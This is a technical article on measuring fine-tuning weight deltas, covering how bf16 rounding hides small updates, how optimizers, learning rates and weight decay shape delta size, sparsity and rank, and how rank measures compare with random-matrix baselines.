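| Model | Learning rate | Success with most weights in bf16 | Success with fp32 master weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁴ | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
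| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The differences were largest at the lower learning rates, as expected if rounding were erasing the updates. The problem was hard to detect from the training loss. For π0.5 at the lower rate, the loss fell to 0.25 with bf16 storage and 0.19 with fp32 master weights, although the bf16 model failed almost every task.

This evidence has limits. The low-rate runs were too short to train either model fully, and the gap for SmolVLA at 10⁻⁴ shrank from 10.2 to 4.2 points when the model replanned its movements more often. The bf16 runs also stored Adam's running averages in bf16, and the study did not test that effect separately. Losing updates isn't always harmful. In an experiment the study cites, a 187-million-weight language model had a lower held-out loss with bf16 storage than with fp32 master weights at a high learning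 rate, but a higher loss at two lower rates.

Supervised fine-tunes by other developers show signs of the same problem. In 40 public fine-tunes of SmolVLA stored in bf16, a median of 22% of the entries in six matrices were identical to those in the base model. A model trained from scratch shared only 0.1% of these entries with the base, so coincidence explains almost none of the matches.

Some software avoids losing small updates by using stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For the weight of 0.02, a step of 10⁻⁶ has a 0.8% chance of moving the stored value by a full bf16 spacing. Over 400 steps in one direction, the weight would have about a 96% chance of moving at least once, whereas ordinary rounding without master weights would never move it. Two runs with identical gradients can therefore differ greatly in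 update sparsity if they use different rounding methods.

Two recent papers focus on updates lost in this way. The robot study cites Shang's *Auditing Invisible Weight Updates with Reference Traces* (2026) for the finding that stochastic rounding recovers most of the lost improvement in training loss. It also cites *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026), which reports lost updates in ternary language models, whose weights take only three values. These updates can disappear when the developer exports the checkpoint, even if training kept them.

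### Whether rounding explains the pattern

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the delta look sparse, but argue that sparsity "cannot be explained by precision alone". They note that verl, a common framework for reinforcement learning, uses fp32 for the optimizer's running averages and for accumulating gradients. In their account, reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour only slightly at each step, and the structure of the pretrained weights directs the larger movements to certain positions. Rounding then hides the smaller movements elsewhere. On this view, the zeros reflect a bias in where training moves the weights, and bf16 makes that bias easier to see.

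Using fp32 inside the optimizer is not enough to establish this. In the noise calculation above, every small step accumulates in fp32, yet 87% of weights near 0.01 are still unchanged after 400 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A delta can therefore be sparse without any bias towards particular positions. The overlap between separate runs is better evidence for a bias, though rounding can produce some of that overlap too.

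The fp32 counts don't rule out a bias either. They show that almost every weight moves, but they count a weight that moves by 10⁻⁹ the same as one that moves by 10⁻⁴. Training could still concentrate most of its movement in a small part of the network. One way to test this is to compare the sizes of the fp32 changes among weights of similar magnitude, for which bf16 has the same spacing. If the weights with visible changes in bf16 moved much further than the others and were in the same places across runs, this would support Zhu's explanation. If all of the weights moved by similar amounts and only some happened to cross a rounding boundary, the apparent subnetwork would be mostly an effect of rounding.

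### Measuring update sparsity

A useful calculation before interpreting any zeros is the share of weights that a step of a given size cannot change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* calls this share E(u). For an update of size u, it is the fraction of weights for which

$$\mathrm{bf16}(w+u) = w \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{bf16}(w-u) = w$$

A step of 10⁻⁵, for example, cannot change any weight above about 0.004. In the part of SmolVLA that produces movements, 88% of the weights are above this threshold. Calculating this percentage requires only the original weights and takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

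If the trainer stored the weights in bf16 without master weights, E(u) is a minimum for the sparsity of the whole delta, as long as u is at least the largest possible step. With Adam's β₂ at 0.95, the largest step is about 1.2 times the peak learning rate. At the default of 0.999 it can be 7.3 times the peak rate, so setting u to the learning rate gives an estimate but not a guaranteed minimum. The fraction of updates actually lost is usually much higher than E(u), because most steps are smaller than the learning rate. For SmolVLA at 10⁻⁴, E(u) was 12%, but measurements during training with all trainable weights in bf16 showed that 79% to 99% of individual updates had no effect.

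In working order, the checks are:

1. Compare the two bf16 files bit by bit, and report the share of identical entries. If you also use a tolerance, give both results.
2. Find out whether training used fp32 master weights. Training checkpoints sometimes contain them even when the released model does not. If both sets are available, compute the delta from them and report how far the weights moved, since a count of exact zeros will usually be close to zero.
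3. For a run without master weights, calculate E(u) from the original weights. For a run with them, use the learning rate and number of steps in the noise formula above, adding up the squared learning rates if the rate varied.
4. Calculate sparsity separately for weights between each pair of neighbouring powers of two. If sparsity rises with weight magnitude about as the noise formula predicts, rounding is a sufficient explanation for the number of zeros. Large differences between layers or positions within the same magnitude range need another explanation.
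5. If you are running the training yourself, copy the weights before an occasional step and count how many stored values stay the same afterwards. With fp32 master weights, almost none should. In the SmolVLA runs, the share was at most 0.2%.

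## Accounting for learning rate, optimizer, weight decay and training length

How far the weights move during fine-tuning depends largely on the learning rate, the number of steps, the optimizer and the weight decay. Rounding then determines which of those movements show up in the checkpoint file. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning often change these settings along with the method. It therefore helps to calculate how much of the difference between two deltas the settings alone would produce before attributing it to the data or the objective.

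### The largest distance Adam can cover

Both of Adam's running averages are weighted sums over past gradients:

$$\hat m_t = \sum_i p_i\, g_i, \qquad \hat v_t = \sum_i q_i\, g_i^2$$

The p values add up to 1, and so do the q values, but the p values favour recent gradients more strongly. Miahi and Belilovsky apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to these sums, which limits the step whatever the gradients were:

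$$\frac{|\hat m_t|}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}} \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i}\Big)^{1/2} \;\longrightarrow\; c = \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}$$

The arrow gives the value for a long run. This c is the source of the earlier ceilings on a single step, about 7.3 times the learning rate at the default betas and 1.165 times with β₂ at 0.95. Leaving weight decay aside, a whole run can therefore move a weight by at most

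$$|\Delta w| \le c \sum_t \eta_t$$

Compared with a constant learning rate, a linear warmup followed by a cosine decay to zero, a common schedule, halves this sum.

Altaf used that schedule for SFT on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,840 steps. The learning rates add up to 0.0184, and default betas would put the strict limit on a weight's movement at 0.13. The delta had a Frobenius norm of 10.4 over about 358 million weights, so the root-mean-square movement was only 0.00055, or 3% of the summed learning rates. Most of the movement must have cancelled out as gradients changed sign.

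### Predicting the size of a delta

A more realistic estimate treats the gradient of each weight as a fixed mean plus independent noise. Let ρ be the mean divided by the gradient's root-mean-square size, so that ρ = 1 means the same gradient at every step and ρ = 0 means pure noise. The expected squared movement is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w^2] \approx (1-\rho^2)\sum_t \eta_t^2 \;+\; \rho^2 \Big(\sum_t \eta_t\Big)^2$$

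The first term describes a random walk, whose distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, and the second describes steady drift, which grows linearly. Momentum spreads each gradient over about ten steps but barely changes the total.

Setting ρ to 0 gives the norm that the recipe alone would produce. Altaf reports the settings and the measured norms for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The predictions below come from the formula above, not from Altaf, and assume that his DPO runs used the same schedule shape as the others.

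| Training data | Peak learning rate | Steps | Predicted norm | Measured norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (SFT) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Wikipedia, words scrambled | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,920 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| Python code | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Python code, longer run | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,820 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 570 | 1.4 | 1.37 |
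| Preference pairs, half swapped | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 570 | 1.4 | 1.37 |

The SFT delta is 7.6 times as large as the DPO delta, but SFT had four times the learning rate and 3.2 times as many steps. Learning rate times the square root of steps predicts a ratio of 7.2, which leaves a factor of about 1.06 for the objective, the data and everything else that differed. The two norms alone therefore don't show that preference training makes a much lighter change than instruction tuning.

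The two code runs used the same learning rate, so they test the square-root scaling with step count separately. Going from 680 to 1,820 steps made the delta 1.60 times as large. A random walk would have given 1.64 times, and steady drift 2.7 times. On SmolLM2-360M, the other model Altaf trained, the same comparison gave 1.66, against a random-walk prediction of 1.58.

The absolute prediction is less accurate for SmolLM2. If its measured matrices hold about 315 million weights, the deltas were between 1.5 times (code) and 2.1 times (scrambled text) as large as the noise formula predicts. Its gradients were apparently more consistent from step to step than Qwen's. A mean gradient about 4% of the gradient's typical size would be enough to explain the SFT result on SmolLM2, compared with 1% on Qwen.

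These are one researcher's runs on two small models, with only 16 short sequences per batch. Larger batches average out more of the noise and leave more drift, so the formula should underestimate the deltas they produce. The formula is still useful because dividing a measured norm by its noise prediction removes most of the effect of learning rate and training length, and the ratio is easier to compare across papers than the norm.

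### How the optimizer shapes a delta

The optimizer affects the rank of a delta as well as its size. A linear layer multiplies each token's input vector x by W, and its gradient adds up one rank-one matrix per token:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

Here δ is the gradient at the layer's output. The rank of G cannot exceed N, the number of tokens in the batch. A step of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts ηG, has the same limit. This limit matters when fine-tuning on a single 20-token fact. It did not constrain the updates in Altaf's runs, where batches held up to 8,192 tokens and the matrices could have rank at most 896.

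Adam can exceed the limit because it rescales each entry separately. On the first step, the running averages contain only one gradient, and the step is simply the learning rate times the sign of each entry. For example:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ -1 & 1 & 3 \\ -3 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \mathrm{sign}(G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient G has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 3. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the same pattern would turn a gradient of rank 2 into a step of rank 1,000, though two directions would still hold 81% of the step's energy. A full-rank delta from Adam therefore doesn't imply that the data pushed the model in many directions.

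In the pretraining experiments of *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026), AdamW's gradients had a lower effective rank in the early steps than those of any other optimizer tested. Output matrices that started at zero were still gaining rank at the end of the run. The paper describes AdamW as building a matrix out of many low-rank steps.

#### SGD in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, a paper presented at the ICML conference, trained models with GRPO under four optimizers. SGD with momentum keeps Adam's averaging of gradients but drops the division by √v, and RMSProp does the reverse. For mathematics, the results on two Qwen3 models were:

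| Optimizer | 8B: accuracy | 8B: unchanged weights | 8B: effective rank | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: unchanged weights | 1.7B: effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 69.5% | 91.30% | 88.5% | 58.2% | 91.09% | 87.8% |
| RMSProp | 71.1% | 86.47% | 85.0% | 59.0% | 86.43% | 87.8% |
| SGD | 70.0% | 99.99% | 26.1% | 56.8% | 99.94% | 24.3% |
| SGD with momentum | 67.3% | 99.99% | 25.9% | 57.7% | 99.94% | 24.5% |

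Accuracy is the mean over six benchmarks with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, and effective rank is a percentage of the maximum. The accuracy differences are small and don't consistently favour one optimizer. Two of the benchmarks are AIME competitions, where scores move in steps of 3.3 points. On code, SGD scored an average of 8.7 points higher than AdamW on first attempts.

The share of changed weights, by contrast, fell from about 9% to well below 1%. *Do We Need Adam?* reports SGD's share as under 0.02% in its abstract and as 0.02% to 0.46%, depending on the setting, in its body. These comparisons used the same model, data and reward, and the models learned about equally well. Most of the variation in sparsity must therefore come from the optimizer and its learning rate, so the number of changed weights cannot measure how much change the task required.

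Momentum made almost no difference to SGD's sparsity, which suggests that Adam's division by √v explains why the two optimizers differ. Without that division, weights with tiny gradients get only tiny updates, which bf16 storage probably hides, so only weights with unusually large gradients show a change. Miahi and Belilovsky had expected that SGD with gradient clipping might be at least as sparse as Adam, but had not tested this.

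The low rank is partly due to the sparsity. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 0.01% of the entries is about 1,700 weights, and having so few nonzero entries limits the matrix to at most 41% of full rank. The measured 26% is lower, so the changed entries probably share rows or columns, but most of the drop from 88% would have happened regardless of where they were.

*Do We Need Adam?* is less convincing on why SGD works. The standard deviation of √v across weights was 22 times larger in SFT than in reinforcement learning, and the paper takes this as a sign that reinforcement learning has less need for separate step sizes. But that need depends on how much √v varies relative to its average. If all gradients were 22 times smaller, the standard deviation would be too, and Adam's steps would stay the same. If √v hardly varied across weights, Adam would act like SGD with a different learning rate, and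 the two should leave similar patterns of change once their deltas were equally large. SGD also needed a much higher nominal learning rate than AdamW, so comparing the fp32 norms of the deltas would help separate their size from their shape.

#### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, by contrast orthogonalises the update to each matrix, which makes all the update's singular values equal, as *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) explains. A single Muon step therefore has full rank by every measure, even if the gradient had only a few strong directions. In that paper's plots of LoRA weight changes during pretraining, its version of Muon kept the spectrum more even than applying Muon separately to each of the two LoRA matrices did.

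Without a correction, the same learning rate would also move the weights much less with Muon than with Adam. An orthogonal 4,096 × 4,096 update has a root-mean-square entry of 1/64, whereas entries in Adam's updates can be close to 1. For this reason, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched different learning-rate ranges when it compared the two in full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for AdamW and from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ for Muon.

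*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon lowers performance, and that restricting the updates, for example with LoRA, reduces the damage. Most released models were pretrained with AdamW, so a Muon delta could look different either because Muon builds its steps differently or because the fine-tune went worse. Altaf lists updates from other optimizers among the baselines he did not test. Until someone measures them, the rank of a delta from an AdamW run is not a safe reference for a Muon run.

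### Removing the effect of weight decay

Weight decay adds a component to the delta that has nothing to do with the data. AdamW shrinks every coordinate at the same rate, as *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) notes, so the component is a small negative multiple of the original matrix:

$$\Delta W = -\kappa W + R, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \prod_t (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx \lambda \sum_t \eta_t$$

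R contains everything that came from gradients. With a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a weight decay of 0.1 and 2,000 steps, κ is 0.004, so the decay component is 0.4% the size of W. This component has the same singular directions and relative singular values as W. Pretrained matrices are far from random, so decay gives the delta some structure even if the fine-tuning data contained none.

Weight decay usually contributes a small part of the total delta. In the noise estimate, the ratio of decay to gradient movement is about λ|w|√T for a run of T steps at a constant learning rate, and the learning rate itself cancels out. For weights of magnitude around 0.015, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 2,000 steps, the ratio is 7%, or half a percent of the energy. The two would become equal only after more than 400,000 steps.

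Decay can have a much larger effect on update sparsity. A weight that starts at a bf16 value must move by 0.2% to 0.4% of its size to round to a different one. If the trainer keeps fp32 master weights, a total decay of 0.4% over the run would move almost every weight that far, even without gradients. A reinforcement learning run with the same decay setting, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 400 steps would shrink the weights by only 0.004%, so decay alone would change none of them. Using the same λ for both runs therefore does not control for decay. Without master weights, common implementations that apply decay separately from the gradient update lose it to rounding because each step's decay is so small, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*.

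If you know the schedule, you can calculate κ and add κW back to the delta. Otherwise, estimate it for each matrix by projecting the delta onto the original weights:

$$\hat\kappa = -\frac{\langle \Delta W, W\rangle}{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}, \qquad R = \Delta W + \hat\kappa W$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matrices entry by entry and summing the products. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a random delta with 5% of its norm, chance would give a κ̂ of about 0.00001, so even weak decay is easy to detect. Gradients can also shrink or enlarge W, and projection removes that part too. Decay gives nearly the same κ in every matrix it applies to. If κ̂ varies a lot between these matrices, the variation probably comes from the gradients, and subtracting it would discard part of the result.

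Theories in which weight decay drives trained matrices towards low rank do not explain a low-rank delta from a short run well. In these theories, decay gradually removes the directions that gradients no longer renew, leaving a matrix built mostly from recent steps. This takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 500,000 for the settings above. After 2,000 steps, a direction without any gradient still has 99.6% of its original strength. These theories also concern the rank of W, whereas the usual claim about fine-tuning concerns ΔW.

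### Why reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT

In their 2025 study of subnetworks, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of reinforcement learning updates mainly to in-distribution data, meaning text to which the model already assigns high probability. Their best evidence comes from reversing the usual pairing of method and data. SFT on a model's own answers, filtered for correctness, left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on out-of-distribution data left only about 7% unchanged in the Zephyr model (6.8% in the text, 7.7% in the table). The training objective cannot explain this reversal, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning updates are inherently sparse.

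This comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, though, because the two runs used different models and methods. The paper acknowledges that it sometimes relied on public checkpoints because controlled experiments were too expensive. By the noise formula, weights near 0.01 must move about 19 times as far for the unchanged share to fall from 91% to 7%. A tenfold difference in learning rate and a fourfold difference in steps would give a factor of 20 if movement grows with the square root of the number of steps.

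The same formula gives very different fractions of unchanged weights for ordinary recipes, regardless of what the model is learning. If Altaf had stored his results in bf16, the SFT recipe would have left about 5% of typical weights unchanged and the DPO recipe about 32%, compared with the 87% calculated earlier for 400 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

Mukherjee and colleagues explain the effect of in-distribution data by arguing that likely sequences require little change to the weights. That is reasonable for SGD, but Adam mostly cancels the size of the gradient, unless the gradient is so small that the constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, dominates the denominator of its update. Miahi and Belilovsky consider this rare, but anyone training a model can check by logging √v.

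A different version of the argument does work with Adam. If a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the expected gradient of the log-probability is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0$$

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. Keeping only correct answers makes the expected gradient nonzero, but it stays small when the model already succeeds most of the time. Text from another author can push the weights in a consistent direction for longer. In the terms used above, in-distribution data should have a lower ρ, and its steps should cancel more.

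How much this matters depends on ρ. Over 400 steps at a constant rate, a ρ of 0.04, the value estimated for SFT on SmolLM2, would increase movement by only 28% compared with pure noise, while a ρ of 0.1 would roughly double it. If the recipes were equal, ρ would have to be about 0.95 to produce the whole factor of 19, which means the gradients would be nearly identical throughout training.

*Do We Need Adam?* reports a cosine between the current gradient and the momentum of 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. This seems to show that SFT gradients are consistent from step to step, but a cosine over the whole gradient depends mostly on the weights with the largest gradients, whereas Adam gives all weights similar steps. If nearly every weight in Altaf's SFT run had received such consistent gradients, the delta would have been about 33 times as large as it was. The two set-ups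 differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Measuring ρ separately for each weight would show whether the consistency is widespread or limited to a few weights with large gradients.

Other evidence is mixed. Miahi and Belilovsky trained the model on answers generated up to 31 steps earlier, and more than 98.5% of weights still stayed the same at each step. This suggests that sparse updates don't require exactly on-policy data, although answers that recent are still close to the model's distribution. Mukherjee and colleagues found little effect from the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point: 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

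The recipe explanation fits the evidence on training length less well. In the PRIME run, sparsity fell early and then levelled off near 80%, whereas a random walk at a constant learning rate would keep reducing it. For 8,000 steps at a constant rate of 10⁻⁶, the noise formula predicts that only 27% of weights near 0.01 would be unchanged, far below the 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Either the effective learning rate was much lower, the weights were larger or stored more coarsely, or the steps cancelled each other out more than independent noise would. Such extra cancellation would support a role for the data or the objective.

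Differences in training recipe are large enough to explain most of the reported gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, but that does not prove that they do. A matched experiment would start several runs from one checkpoint, with the same problems, optimizer settings, weight decay, schedule, number of steps and tokens per batch. One group would use SFT on the model's own correct answers, and the other would use SFT on correct answers by other authors. Each group would include runs at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, with fp32 master weights saved at the end.

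If the recipe explains the gap, both groups should be sparse at the lower learning rate and much denser at the higher one. If in-distribution data explains it, the groups should differ clearly at both rates. Adding a reinforcement learning run at 10⁻⁶ would test the effect of the objective. The comparison has to match runs at low learning rates because Miahi and Belilovsky found instability at higher ones.

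Researchers should also report how much each model improved, because a model may learn too little from SFT on unfamiliar text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ to be useful. Developers would then have to use a higher learning rate, so the data would still affect sparsity in practice. But the resulting dense delta would not show that SFT needs to change more of the network than reinforcement learning does.

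## Comparing the rank of a delta with random matrices

Two of the looser measures of rank that researchers use for deltas can give 93% and 1% of full rank for the same matrix. To interpret a published figure, you need to know which formula the researchers used and what value it gives for a random matrix.

### Five measures of rank

Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of an m × n delta, and let r be the smaller of m and n. Each direction has a share p of the energy and a share q of the plain sum of singular values:

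$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Altaf compares five measures:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{threshold count} &= \text{number of } i \text{ with } \sigma_i \ge 0.01\,\sigma_1 \\
\text{energy rank} &= \text{smallest } k \text{ with } p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9 \\
\text{effective rank (eRank)} &= \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big) \\
\text{participation ratio} &= 1 \Big/ \sum_i p_i^2 \\
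\text{stable rank} &= \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2 \,/\, \sigma_1^2 = 1/p_1
\end{aligned}$$

He divides each by r so that he can average over matrices of different shapes.

If ten directions were equally strong and all others were zero, the energy rank would be 9 and the other four measures would be 10. The measures disagree more when the directions have unequal strengths. Suppose the top direction holds 10% of the energy in a matrix with thousands of directions. The stable rank is then 10, however the other 90% is distributed. The participation ratio cannot exceed 100. The energy rank can be in the thousands, because the top direction supplies only a ninth of the required 90%. The threshold count includes every direction with at least one ten-thousandth of the top direction's energy, so it can easily equal r. The effective rank also gives weak directions a lot of weight because it uses σ instead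 of σ², and a direction with a hundredth of the top direction's energy has a tenth of its singular value.

Three of the measures belong to one family, the Rényi ranks:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

R counts the nonzero directions at α = 0, equals the participation ratio at α = 2, and becomes the stable rank as α goes to infinity. R never increases with α for any matrix, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not evidence about fine-tuning. How far each measure falls below its value for noise can be informative.

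Names for rank measures are not standardised. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) defines "effective rank" as the trace of a matrix divided by its largest eigenvalue. Applying that definition to ΔWΔWᵀ gives the stable rank of ΔW, which can be tens of times smaller than the entropy-based effective rank.

### Values for a random matrix

The noise baseline for the stable rank takes only a few steps to derive. Let G be an m × n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s. It has mn entries, so its squared Frobenius norm is about mns². For a fixed input of length one, each of the m outputs has standard deviation s, and the output has length about s√m. Some inputs happen to line up with accidental patterns in G and produce longer outputs. In a large matrix, the longest has length about s(√m + √n), a result known as the Bai–Yin limit.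 The stable rank is therefore

$$\frac{\lVert G\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} \approx \frac{mn\,s^2}{s^2(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2} = \frac{mn}{(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2}$$

The standard deviation cancels out. For a square matrix, the formula gives a quarter of full rank, which is 1,024 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes all the singular values of such a matrix, not just the largest. For a large matrix, a histogram of the singular values looks nearly the same on every random draw. It is smooth, with sharp edges, and almost no values fall outside them. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) gives the edges as s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m) for m ≤ n. Changing s stretches the histogram, but its shape depends only on the ratio of m to n. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) plots the law for matrices with one side of 4,000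 and the other between 4,000 and 16,000. In the square case the singular values go down almost to zero, while at 4,000 × 16,000 the smallest is a third of the largest.

The noise values of all five measures follow from the law. For three shapes found in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they are:

| Measure, as a share of r | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 11,008 | 1,024 × 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
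| Threshold count | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Effective rank | 80.5% | 95% | 97% |
| Energy rank | 51% | 71% | 76% |
| Participation ratio | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Stable rank | 25% | 39% | 44% |

An energy rank of 60% would be above noise for a square matrix and below it for the other two shapes. The average over a model depends on its mix of matrix shapes, so raw values are hard to compare across models. In Altaf's measurements, the average stable rank of noise is 0.434 for matrices shaped like Qwen2.5-0.5B's and 0.336 for those shaped like OLMo 2 1B's.

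### A synthetic example

Suppose that in a hypothetical 4,096 × 4,096 delta, eight planted directions share 20% of the energy equally and Gaussian noise makes up the other 80%. If the total energy is 1, the planted directions have singular values of about 0.159, while the noise singular values range from almost 0 to 0.028.

| Measure, as a share of full rank | Synthetic delta | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
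| Threshold count | 93% | 99% |
| Effective rank | 77.7% | 80.5% |
| Energy rank | 47% | 51% |
| Participation ratio | 4.5% | 50% |
| Stable rank | 1% | 25% |

The threshold is 1% of 0.159, or 0.0016, and only about 7% of the noise directions fall below it. For the energy rank, the eight planted directions supply 20 of the required 90 percentage points, and it takes about 1,900 noise directions to supply the other 70. The stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the energy, which is 2.5%, so it is about 39 out of 4,096.

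This delta could accurately be called "nearly full-rank" or "highly concentrated", and a reader could not infer the eight planted directions from either number. The threshold count also depends on the cutoff. When the cutoff is 10% of the largest singular value instead of 1%, the count falls to 32% of full rank, compared with 87% for pure noise. When it is 20%, only the eight planted directions are counted, while the count for pure noise is still 75% of full rank.

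Counting the singular values that exceed the largest one expected from noise avoids an arbitrary cutoff. A Gaussian matrix with the same norm as this delta has a largest singular value of about 0.031, and exactly eight of the delta's singular values exceed it. The count can miss weak structure, because a single extra direction holding less than about 0.02% of the energy would not stand out from the noise.

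### Measured deltas

Altaf trained all attention and feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M for three passes over 10,000 instruction examples. He compared each delta with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise. The averages over all measured matrices, with the gap showing how far the delta falls below noise, were:

| Measure | Qwen SFT | Noise | Gap | SmolLM2 SFT | Noise | Gap |
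|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.951 | 0.996 | 5% |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.755 | 0.908 | 17% |
| Energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.439 | 0.659 | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.145 | 0.668 | 78% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.025 | 0.354 | 93% |

Altaf warns that a reader who sees the 97% without the noise value beside it will conclude the update is diffuse, as he did at first. The same delta has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than noise. As in the synthetic example, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, but a long tail of weak directions holds most of the energy. The top direction of the Qwen delta holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise.

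A single outlier does not explain the low stable rank. Removing the top direction raises it only to 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise with its own top direction removed. However, the average hides large differences between types of matrix. In the Qwen delta, the stable rank is 0.032 for the query matrices, about one eighth of their noise value, and 0.251 for the value matrices, about half of theirs.

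The cutoff matters for these deltas too. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value lowers the threshold count from 0.973 to 0.787 for Qwen and from 0.951 to 0.458 for SmolLM2. The count for noise is 0.964 at the 10% cutoff.

Altaf then measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints, including post-training stages and specialists for code and mathematics:

| Delta | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above the noise edge |
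|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 | 46 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 | 140 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 243 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 | 137 |
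| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 114 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 61 |

All thirteen have threshold counts of at least 90% and stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The last column gives the average number of singular values per matrix that exceed the largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix of the same size.

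The released deltas also show that concentration varies a lot among instruction-tuned models. The delta for the official instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.280, almost three times that of Altaf's own SFT run from the same base model, and he does not know why.

Altaf's paper is a single-author preprint, and the largest model he trained himself has 0.5 billion weights. The released pairs extend the measurements to 8 billion weights, but their developers used different data and settings, so these pairs can't show what caused the concentration. The noise values are easy to check with the stable-rank formula, which gives an average of 0.432 over the seven matrix types in a Qwen2.5-0.5B layer, close to the 0.434 he measured with Gaussian matrices.

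### The rounding floor

Saving a model in bf16 can give a delta directions that did not come from training. Each weight's rounding error is roughly uniform within half the gap between adjacent bf16 values, in either direction. If the two checkpoints have independent rounding errors, the delta contains a nearly random matrix whose norm is about 0.16% to 0.32% of the weights' norm. This matrix hardly affects a delta that is 10% of the size of the weights, but in a delta of 0.3% it can be as large as the effect of training.

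Altaf uses Weyl's inequality to separate the effects of training from those of rounding. Adding an error matrix E to a delta changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of E. So if training had changed a matrix in only k directions, every singular value of the stored delta after the first k would be no larger than the largest singular value of E. He simulated the rounding errors for each released pair, took the largest singular value of the simulated error matrix as the rounding floor, and counted how many of the delta's singular values exceeded it.

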